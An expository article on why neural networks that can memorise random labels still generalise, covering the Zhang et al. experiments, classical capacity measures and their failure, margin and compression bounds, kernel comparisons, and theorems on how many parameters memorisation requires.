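# Networks that memorise random labels, and when a network can be modelled as an arbitrary function

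## Training sets, function classes and measures of capacity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks can match almost any examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) found that they can even match photographs with randomly assigned labels. Some theorists therefore ignore the network's layers and millions of weights, write "let f be any function", and work out which f would be best. This makes their proofs much shorter. Whether a network's ability to fit any labels justifies treating it as any function depends on what "fit" and "any function" mean, and people use the phrase "it can fit anything" for several different claims.

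### A network and its training

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To build one by machine learning, an engineer collects a training set of $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an input stored as a list of numbers and $y_i$ is its label. The engineer then picks a formula with free parameters and has a computer search for parameter values that make the formula agree with the labels.

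In a neural network the formula consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A popular choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With a single number as input and one layer of $m$ neurons, the whole network is

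$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j x + b_j),$$

which has $3m + 1$ parameters. Its graph is a chain of straight segments with at most $m$ corners. Extra layers and extra inputs do not change this in kind: Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous functions that consist of finitely many linear pieces. A classifier with ten labels has ten outputs and picks the label with the highest score. With two labels, the sign of a single output is enough.

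A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. This is usual in practice. Petersen and Zech compare well-known entrants in the ImageNet competition, which supplied 1.2 million training images. All of these networks had more parameters than images, and the largest had about a thousand times as many.

A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how wrong an output is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training needs something smoother, such as the squared difference between output and label. Averaging the loss gives two quantities that are easy to confuse:

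$$\text{training loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad \text{population loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution from which we assume all examples come, both old and new. Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, so engineers can't compute the population loss. They use the test loss instead, which is the average loss over examples held back from training. A network memorises (or interpolates) its training set when it fits every training example exactly, whether or not the labels follow a pattern. Its training loss is then zero, but its population loss can still be as high as that of guessing.

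The usual search procedure is stochastic gradient descent. It starts from random weights $w_0$. At each step it draws a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient $G_k$ of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change), and moves the weights a short distance the other way:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - h_k G_k,$$

where $h_k$ is the step size. On average $G_k$ equals the gradient over the full training set, which would cost too much to compute at every step when there are millions of examples. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. The procedure uses only the training examples. Where many settings of the weights reach zero training loss, the architecture, the starting point and the details of the steps settle which one it ends at.

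### Shattering, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

A network's function class, $\mathcal{H}$, is the set of functions that its architecture can compute as the weights take all possible values. Classical learning theory measures how rich a class is because a very rich class would fit any labels, so a good fit from it is weak evidence of anything.

The oldest measure of capacity for classifiers with two labels is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some function in the class produces that labelling.

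The functions on a line that equal 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. An interval can cover both, either or neither of two points, but with three points, no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible. Half-planes, which label one side of a straight line 1 and the other side 0, have VC dimension 3, and their counterparts in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d + 1$. VC dimension does not equal the number of parameters in general, although it does in these examples. Petersen and Zech give the class of functions that equal 1 where $\sin(wx) \ge 0$ and 0 elsewhere, which has one parameter, $w$, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

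Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a VC dimension of at least $m$ requires only that the class shatter some set of $m$ points. For example, half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle but not three points on a line. So a VC dimension above $n$ does not guarantee that a class can memorise a particular set of $n$ training inputs.

What the measure buys is a guarantee about new data. If the VC dimension is $k$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class has a population error rate within

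$$\sqrt{\frac{2k \log(en/k)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its training error rate. For half-planes, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.09. When $k = n$ the first term alone is $\sqrt{2}$, and since no error rate exceeds 1, the guarantee is empty. Petersen and Zech also state a converse: when $k$ is large compared with $n$, every learning algorithm has some data distribution on which it has a substantial chance of doing noticeably worse than the best function in the class. That result concerns the worst distribution for the algorithm. It leaves open what happens on photographs.

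Rademacher complexity measures richness on the actual inputs, and it is closer to an experiment. Give each training input a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and score each function $h$ in the class by its agreement with those signs:

$$A(h, \sigma) = \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}.$$

Take the best score in the class, and average it over all $2^n$ patterns of signs, which are equally likely:

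$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{\sigma \in \{-1, +1\}^n} \; \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} A(h, \sigma).$$

The symbol "sup" stands for the largest value that functions in the class attain or come arbitrarily close to. Two inputs, $x_1 < x_2$, and functions with values $\pm 1$ are enough to show how it works.

| Class | Sign patterns it produces on $(x_1, x_2)$ | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
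| A single function, always $+1$ | $(+,+)$ | 0 |
| The two constant functions | $(+,+)$, $(-,-)$ | 1/2 |
| Thresholds: $-1$ left of some point, $+1$ from there on | $(+,+)$, $(-,-)$, $(-,+)$ | 3/4 |
| Any class that shatters both inputs | all four | 1 |

The last row holds for any number of inputs. If the class can produce every sign pattern on $n$ points, there is always an $h$ with $h(x_i) = \sigma_i$ for every $i$, so each term in the sum is $\sigma_i^2 = 1$ and the average is exactly 1. The complexity of the class of two constant functions falls as inputs are added, to about 0.08 on 100 inputs.

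*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) restates the corresponding guarantee from a standard textbook, which bounds the population error by the training error plus $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H})$ plus a term that shrinks with $n$. When the complexity is 1, this bound is as uninformative as the VC bound at $k = n$. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion for their own networks, whose complexity they expected to be close to 1. Nobody can compute the supremum exactly for a large network, so in practice, as Becker and colleagues note, researchers approximate it by training on random labels. This can underestimate the supremum but never overestimate it, because the trained network is only one member of the class and its agreement with the signs cannot exceed the best in the class.

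Neither measure depends on which function training selects. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) illustrates what this leaves out with a polynomial of very high degree, fitted with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of $x$. When the data lie on a straight line, many polynomials pass through every point, and the penalty selects the line. When the data are pure noise, the same model uses the high powers to fit the noise. The set of available functions is the same in both cases. A preference among functions that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. In a neural network, it can come from the architecture and the training procedure without an explicit penalty.

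Some guarantees do take a preference into account. In one that Wilson uses, the theorist fixes a weighting $P$ over a countable list of functions before seeing the data, and the gap between training and population error for a function $h$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

again with probability at least $1-\delta$. A function with a large weight gets a tight bound even if the list also contains functions that fit every possible labelling of the training set.

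### Bounded measurable functions

All the classes above are defined by a formula with parameters. A theorist can also drop the formula and allow every bounded measurable function. "Measurable" means roughly that, for any threshold $t$, the set of inputs at which $f$ exceeds $t$ has a well-defined probability. Practically every function a person could write down is measurable, and the exceptions are deliberate constructions from set theory. "Bounded" means that the values stay within a fixed range, say from $-1$ to $1$, so every average is finite. These are the only conditions, so the function need not be smooth or even continuous, and its value at one input does not constrain its value at another.

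A simple member of this class is the step function that equals 0 for $x < 0$ and 1 for $x \ge 0$. It jumps at a single point. No ReLU network equals it, since ReLU networks are continuous, but two neurons come close:

$$f_k(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(kx + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(kx).$$

This is 0 up to $x = -1/k$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0$, and stays there. For inputs spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$, the average squared difference from the step is $1/(6k)$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. At any fixed input the network's output equals the step's value once $k$ is large enough, but for every $k$ the difference is close to 1 just to the left of zero. The networks also need ever larger weights as they approach the step. Petersen and Zech prove that this is unavoidable whenever networks of a fixed architecture converge, in average squared error, to a function that the architecture cannot represent.

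For any training set with distinct inputs and labels $\pm 1$, the unrestricted class contains the function with $f(x_i) = y_i$ at each training input and $f(x) = 0$ everywhere else. This function is bounded and measurable, and it has zero training loss whatever the labels are. If no single input has positive probability under $\mathcal{D}$, its population loss is the same as that of the constant function 0, because the $n$ training inputs contribute nothing to the average. Since the labels are arbitrary, the unrestricted class shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. With values between $-1$ and $1$, its Rademacher complexity is 1 on any distinct inputs.

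Theorists work with a class this large because its best function is easy to find. The Bayes risk is the lowest population loss over all measurable functions. In this class, a function's value at one input doesn't restrict its values at others, so one can minimise the loss separately at each input. For squared loss, the best output at $x$ is the average label among examples with that input, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. This method doesn't work for a network, because changing one weight generally changes the output at many inputs.

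### Four claims behind "it can fit anything"

Zhao separates three conditions for a useful network. Its class must contain a good function or something close to one, training must find it, and the function found must do well on unseen data. People use the phrase "a network can fit anything" without separating these conditions, and it can refer to at least four claims. A one-dimensional example has inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0.

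- *Finite-sample expressivity.* For any $n$ distinct inputs and any labels, some setting of the weights reproduces the labels exactly. In the example, some weights give a graph that passes through all four points, and other weights do the same for each of the fifteen other ways of assigning zeros and ones. The size of the network may depend on $n$, but it has to be fixed before the labels are known.

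- *Trainability.* Stochastic gradient descent, started from ordinary random weights, actually arrives at such a setting. The effective capacity of a model is the size of the largest training set for which this happens. The claim concerns a search procedure, and weights may exist that no practical search would find.

- *Universal approximation.* For any continuous target function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the target at every point of the region. Here the target might be a sine wave over the whole stretch from 1 to 4, and the required size of the network may depend on both the target and the tolerance. Universal approximation theorems have this form. They assert that a network exists and are silent on how to find it from data.

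- *Freedom on new inputs.* The function that training returns may take any values away from the training inputs. In the example, the output at 2.5, halfway between two points with the label 1, might be 1 or 0 or $-40$, and neither the architecture nor the training procedure gives a reason to expect one of these over another.

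## The random-label experiments

As Zhao describes it, the gap between finite-sample expressivity and trainability left theorists some hope before 2016. Even if a deep network could represent functions that fit noise, the combination of natural images and stochastic gradient descent might keep training from reaching them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels with random ones and training standard image classifiers as usual.

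### Six versions of the data

The method is a variant of the randomisation test, a standard statistical tool in which researchers deliberately break the relation between two variables, repeat the procedure, and see what changes. A picture of a dog might be randomly labelled "airplane" and keep that label throughout training. Because no rule connects images to labels any more, Zhang and colleagues expected training to fail, or at least to slow down a lot.

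Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held back. There were six versions of it:

- *True labels*: the original data.
- *Partly corrupted labels*: with probability $p$, an image gets a class drawn at random in place of its own label.
- *Random labels*: every image gets a random class.
- *Shuffled pixels*: one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
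- *Random pixels*: a different rearrangement for each image.
- *Gaussian noise*: random pixels with the same mean and variance as the photographs.

The last three matter because two of the networks were convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which suits photographs because their neighbouring pixels are related. Rearranging the pixels or replacing them with noise removes that advantage.

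The convolutional networks were scaled-down versions of Inception and AlexNet. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, which have no filters and connect each neuron to every neuron in the next layer. One had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and the other had three such layers. The step size started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the rest, and shrank by 5% per epoch. The researchers turned off the usual regularisers, which are meant to discourage overfitting: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (silencing random neurons during training) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images). They kept all these settings the same when they replaced the true labels with random ones.

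### What the networks fitted

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained without regularisers. One row leaves out batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 82.00 | 100.0 / 10.12 |
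| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

Inception has 33 parameters for every training image and reproduces all 50,000 random labels. AlexNet gets 90 of them wrong and the smaller perceptron 330. By a strict standard, these two did not quite memorise the set, although Zhang and colleagues write that both reach zero training loss.

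The test accuracies in the last column are about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The training labels carry no information about the test labels, so any function fitted to them would score about the same, whether it was smooth or discontinuous at every point. These accuracies are therefore not evidence that the trained networks take arbitrary values on new images.

The networks also fitted the images with rearranged pixels and the pure noise. With partly corrupted labels, they fitted the training set perfectly at every level of $p$, and the test error climbed steadily to 90% as $p$ rose. So at intermediate levels, a single network memorises the wrong labels and still classifies new images better than chance. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

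The larger test used ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, and the full-size Inception V3.

| Labels | Regularisers in use | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | None | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | None | 95.20 | 0.11 |
| Random | Weight decay | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |

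At 95.20% accuracy, the network still fails to predict the assigned label for about 61,000 images. Zhang and colleagues did not tune for random labels and thought they could probably reach 100% if they did. Adding dropout to weight decay improved the fit to random labels, though one would expect a regulariser to worsen it.

They concluded that explicit regularisation may help on new data but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance there. The results for true labels support this. Without any regulariser, Inception V3's accuracy on ImageNet drops by 18 points but is still 59.80%, where guessing gives 0.1%. The claim that regularisers hardly affect the fitting of random labels has weaker support. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random labels with weight decay on, but AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge. None of the random-label runs in the tables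 used data augmentation, which was the most effective regulariser on ImageNet's true labels.

### Why the classical bounds become empty

The guarantees based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity bound the population error by the training error plus some term $C$. If $C$ does not depend on the labels, the same $C$ applies to a run on true labels and a run on random ones. When Inception memorises random labels, its training error is 0 and its population error is 0.9, so $C$ must be at least 0.9, unless the training set is one of the rare ones that the guarantee excludes. For the run on true labels, the guaranteed bound is therefore at least 90%, the error rate of random guessing, although the actual test error was 14.25%. It remains to check that the classical measures do not depend on the labels.

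VC dimension does so by definition, since it depends only on the function class. It must also be large. Merging the ten classes into two groups of five turns random ten-way labels into random two-way labels, and a network that fits the ten-way labels also fits the two-way ones. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard counting result, a class of VC dimension $k$ can produce at most $\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}$ of the $2^n$ labellings of $n$ points. If the class fits at least half of all labellings, as success on random draws suggests, then $k$ is about $n/2$ or more. At $k = n/2$ the first term of the VC guarantee is $\sqrt{\log(2e)} \approx 1.3$, so the guarantee is vacuous.

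In theory, this was no surprise. Zhao notes that the VC guarantee for networks is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and Inception has far too few examples for that. But the class might have been rich enough to fit random labels only on contrived inputs, or only in regions that gradient descent never reaches. The experiment ruled out both possibilities for these networks and these images.

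Rademacher complexity does depend on the inputs, but both runs use the same photographs. Even the one-layer perceptron, which fits 99.34% of the random labels, would have a correlation of at least $2 \times 0.9934 - 1 \approx 0.987$ with random signs once the classes are merged into two. One sign pattern is enough to estimate the average over all patterns, because flipping one of the 50,000 signs changes the highest achievable correlation by at most $2/50{,}000$, so it varies very little from one random pattern to another. The complexity is therefore close to its maximum of 1.

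Uniform stability concerns the training algorithm $A$ instead of the function class. An algorithm is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \gamma$$

for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. Zhao proves that the expected gap between population and training loss equals the average amount by which the loss on a fresh example falls when that example takes a place in the training set. Under uniform stability this amount is at most $\gamma$. With random labels, the error on a fresh example averages 0.9 while the example is outside the training set and 0 once it is inside, so $\gamma$ is at least 0.9. And $\gamma$ is a worst case over all training sets, so it is no smaller when the labels are true.

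Two of the five researchers, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had published a stability analysis of stochastic gradient descent with Yoram Singer in 2016. Zhang and colleagues call its treatment of neural networks pessimistic because it allows only a few passes over the data, and they conclude that training networks over many passes is not uniformly stable. This argument does not rule out weaker kinds of stability, which take the data into account, but the weakest of these is equivalent to a bound on the generalisation gap, which is what needs to be explained.

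Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that if a class can produce every labelling of the training set, an analysis that only counts labellings, as VC dimension does, cannot distinguish it from the collection of all possible functions. This comes close to the assumption that a network can be modelled as an arbitrary function, but it describes a limit on what counting can detect. Two classes can produce the same labellings on $n$ points and differ everywhere else, as ReLU networks of a fixed size and bounded measurable functions do.

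### Measures that separate true labels from random ones

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. If the measure's values for natural and random labels agree, they write, "it could not possibly be a good measure of generalization".

Bartlett and colleagues had already proposed a measure that gives different values. It starts from the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. It then takes into account how steep the network is. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the spectral norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The product of these norms over all layers limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. With a correction for how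 far the weights are from a reference network, the product becomes the spectral complexity $R$, and the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{wrong label}] \le \hat{r}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\lVert X \rVert_2\, R}{\gamma n}\,\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat{r}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, $\lVert X \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the inputs, $W$ is the largest layer width, and $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A function with a jump is infinitely steep at the jump, so a measure based on steepness, unlike a count of labellings, distinguishes networks from unrestricted functions.

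Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet without regularisers on CIFAR-10, with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked much the same, but after division by $R \lVert X \rVert_2 / n$, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The measure is imperfect because it makes CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, about as hard with its true labels as CIFAR-10 is with random ones. They point out that test error on CIFAR-100 is indeed high, but a network can learn something from its true labels, which it can't do with random ones.

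In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter found a more serious problem with bounds of this family. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, the second half of a retrospective on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, recounts their results. When they trained five-layer networks on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits, the test error fell but the bounds rose. They also trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. It did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network got every one wrong, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point. In a similar linear example, they proved that any guarantee that holds for all functions in a class at once has to allow for such sets, which makes the guarantee useless.

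Wilson argues that bounds that give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ in advance also pass the 2021 test. The weight can come from the number of bits $b$ in a compressed file of the trained network, with $\log(1/P(h)) \le b \log 2 + 2\log b$. With 50,000 examples and zero training error, the bound guarantees an error below 50% if the network compresses to about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label CIFAR-10's training images, and each needs a different function, so for almost all of them the file needs at least about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 1.07, which guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. For true labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result that puts the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 below 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Nagarajan and Kolter extended their criticism to many bounds of the closely related PAC-Bayes type,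 which weight whole distributions over functions. But whatever happens in constructed examples, 16.6% is an informative figure for a real data set.

### Linear models and kernels

Much of this behaviour has nothing to do with depth, and Zhang and colleagues made the comparison themselves. Take a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with at least as many weights as examples. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as a vector $y$. If the rows are linearly independent, $Xw = y$ has a solution for every $y$, so the model can fit any labels, and if there are more weights than examples it has infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent picks one of them. Each of its steps adds a multiple of some training input to $w$, so if it starts from zero it always has $w = X^\top \alpha$ for some coefficients $\alpha$. Substituting this into $Xw = y$ gives

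$$XX^\top \alpha = y,$$

which has exactly one solution. The corresponding $w$ is the shortest of all the vectors that fit the data.

The equation depends on the inputs only through their inner products. Replacing those with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, gives a much more flexible model that is just as easy to solve. Zhang and colleagues did this without regularisation, using a Gaussian kernel, which treats two images as similar when their pixel values are close. The test error was 1.2% on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, which is slightly better than either perceptron in the table above. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters, the CIFAR-10 error fell to 17%, close to the 14.25% of Inception without regularisers.

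The length of $w$ does not explain these successes. On MNIST, a preprocessing step that halved the test error increased the length from about 220 to 390. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) proves the stronger result that an overparameterised linear model can fit any training data and have a test error as close to zero as one likes, even when its weights are arbitrarily large and arbitrarily far from the true ones.

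Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reproduced the random-label result with logistic regression, a linear classifier, using 785 parameters and 800 images of the digits 0 and 1. With weak regularisation, the model memorised random labels perfectly and generalised well from true ones. Having slightly fewer parameters than examples can be enough to memorise the labels, because a two-way classifier only has to get the sign of its output right. Smith and Le also used the training set alone to calculate the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model gives to the training labels on average over all settings of its weights. For random labels, the evidence was lower than for a model that guesses by coin flip at every strength of regularisation. For true labels, it was higher than for the coin-flip model over a range of strengths,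 and it peaked where the test loss was lowest.

Kernel models show the effect at a larger scale. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found that Laplacian kernels, which give less smooth functions than Gaussian ones, easily fit random labels. On six real and two synthetic data sets, kernel models that fitted the training data exactly did very well on test data, even with a lot of noise in the labels. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) repeated the experiment on partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels with a Gaussian process, a kernel model that assigns probabilities to functions directly. Wilson reports that it fitted the altered labels without error, and that its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of altered labels rose, as a network's does.

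If fixed kernels can do all this, the ability to memorise noise and still generalise from real labels does not set deep networks apart. Wilson suggests that they are distinctive because they learn a measure of similarity from the data, whereas a standard kernel's measure is fixed in advance. He also doubts that stochastic gradient descent explains why training finds functions that generalise. In one study he cites, researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones. He argues that, among the weight settings that fit real data, those that generalise far outnumber those that don't, so a search would have to be actively adversarial to find one that generalises poorly.

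### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Researchers usually read the result pessimistically. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, ask what we can learn about a network's performance on new data from its performance on its training data, and write that Zhang and colleagues had shown the answer could be "nothing at all". When the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine republished the work in 2021, the accompanying commentary, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, called it a fundamental new theoretical challenge.

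Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because bounds that weight functions by simplicity had existed for decades. He particularly objects to a sentence in the original conclusion, which denied that anyone had yet found an exact mathematical sense in which such large networks are simple, and he says the authors still held this position in 2021. The 2021 conclusion leaves that sentence out, though much of the surrounding paragraph is the same. Wilson is right that the 2021 paper gives these simplicity-based bounds only one sentence. But he concedes that versions with useful numbers for large networks became widely visible only later, and his own CIFAR-10 example dates from 2022. The original sentence therefore seems a fair description of what anyone could calculate for these networks in 2016, when the theory existed but had not yet produced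 useful numbers for them.

The LessWrong retrospective is harsher on the theorists. Its first half, narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), defines deep learning theory as it stood in 2016 as the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to deep networks and derive bounds that explain their behaviour in practice. The second half says that Zhang and colleagues arguably signalled the end of that programme and that nobody has yet found such bounds. That verdict takes little account of the compression bounds, and it covers only one kind of theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same week, argues that such a theory is emerging. The puzzle remains a standard starting point for new work. *Memorization in image classification* (2026), for example, opens with it, then examines when a network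 has the capacity to memorise its training set and which solution it then reaches.

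## How many parameters it takes to memorise a dataset

The networks that memorised CIFAR-10's random labels had between 24 and 35 parameters for every training image. In principle they needed far fewer, but measurements show that ordinary training memorises much less with a given number of parameters than the theorems prove possible.

### A two-layer network with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues accompanied their experiments with a theorem. For any $n$ distinct inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in $d$ dimensions and any real labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, some two-layer network (one hidden layer and an output) with $2n + d$ weights reproduces every label exactly. The network is

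$$f(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot z - b_j).$$

All $n$ hidden neurons share the vector $a$, which has $d$ entries. Each neuron has its own threshold $b_j$ and output weight $w_j$. The proof constructs the weights in three steps.

1. Project the inputs to a line. Choose $a$ so that the numbers $x_i = a \cdot z_i$ are all different. Two inputs collide only if $a$ is perpendicular to their difference, and there are only $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a randomly chosen direction works with probability 1. Then renumber the inputs so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$.

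2. Interleave the thresholds, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Neuron $j$ then outputs zero on the first $j - 1$ inputs and something positive on all the others.

3. Solve for the output weights. The requirement $f(z_i) = y_i$ is a system of linear equations $Aw = y$ with $A_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - b_j)$. Every entry above the diagonal of $A$ is zero, and the diagonal entries $x_i - b_i$ are positive. Such a triangular matrix is always invertible, so there is exactly one solution for every $y$, and one can find it a weight at a time:

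$$w_i = \frac{y_i - \sum_{j<i} w_j (x_i - b_j)}{x_i - b_i}.$$

Only the output weights depend on the labels. One can fix $a$ and the thresholds as soon as the inputs are known.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so $d$ is 2,352 and the theorem's network has 102,352 weights, about a twelfth as many as their smallest network. The count is this low because all the neurons share the same input weights $a$. In a standard fully connected layer, each neuron has its own input weights, which would bring the total to $n(d+2)$, or about 118 million.

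Now take the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels 1, −1 and 1. With $d = 1$ and $a = 1$ the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives $w_1 = 2$. The second becomes $3 + 0.5\,w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -8$, and the third becomes $5 - 12 + 0.5\,w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 16$. The network fits all three labels, but it outputs −4 for an input of 2.5 and 11 for an input of 4.

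The weights grow because each neuron has to cancel the slope that the earlier ones have built up. With evenly spaced inputs and thresholds halfway between them, the output at the threshold after input $k$ is $2y_k$ minus the output at the threshold before it. If the labels alternate, these outputs are $2, -4, 6, -8, \ldots$. If the labels are random signs, the outputs grow in size like a random walk, reaching about 450 after 50,000 inputs. Zhang and colleagues remark that the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ can give reasonable bounds on the weights, but the eigenvalue alone does not bound them, because $A$ is not symmetric. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, which would limit the length of $w$ to about 3.5 if $A$ were symmetric, but the actual length is 18.

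The labels themselves don't force any of this. The network

$$g(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$$

joins the same three points with straight lines, and its output never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

| Input | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network from the proof | 1 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 11 |
| Straight-line network | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

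Both networks memorise the training set. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to expect training to return one function rather than the other.

The network can be narrower if it is deeper. Zhang and colleagues cut the line into blocks of consecutive points, use one layer for each block, and add a switch that passes on the output for the block containing the input. For any depth $k$, the network then has width proportional to $n/k$, and the number of weights is still proportional to $n + d$.

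A network needs at least $n$ parameters to memorise $n$ arbitrary real labels. Its $n$ outputs are a piecewise polynomial function of its weights, and such a function cannot cover all of $n$-dimensional space with fewer than $n$ weights. Class labels can require fewer parameters, because they come from a short list and a single weight can encode many of them.

### Fewer parameters with more precise weights

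For class labels, researchers first reduced the number of neurons needed, and then the number of parameters. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that three-layer ReLU networks can memorise most datasets of size $n$ with about $\sqrt{n}$ hidden neurons. But two neighbouring layers of $\sqrt{n}$ neurons have $n$ connections between them, so the number of parameters was still proportional to $n$. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, reduced the number of parameters to about $n^{2/3}$. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced it to about $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For 50,000 examples $\sqrt{n}$ is 224, although the constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves out would make the actual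 number of parameters considerably higher.

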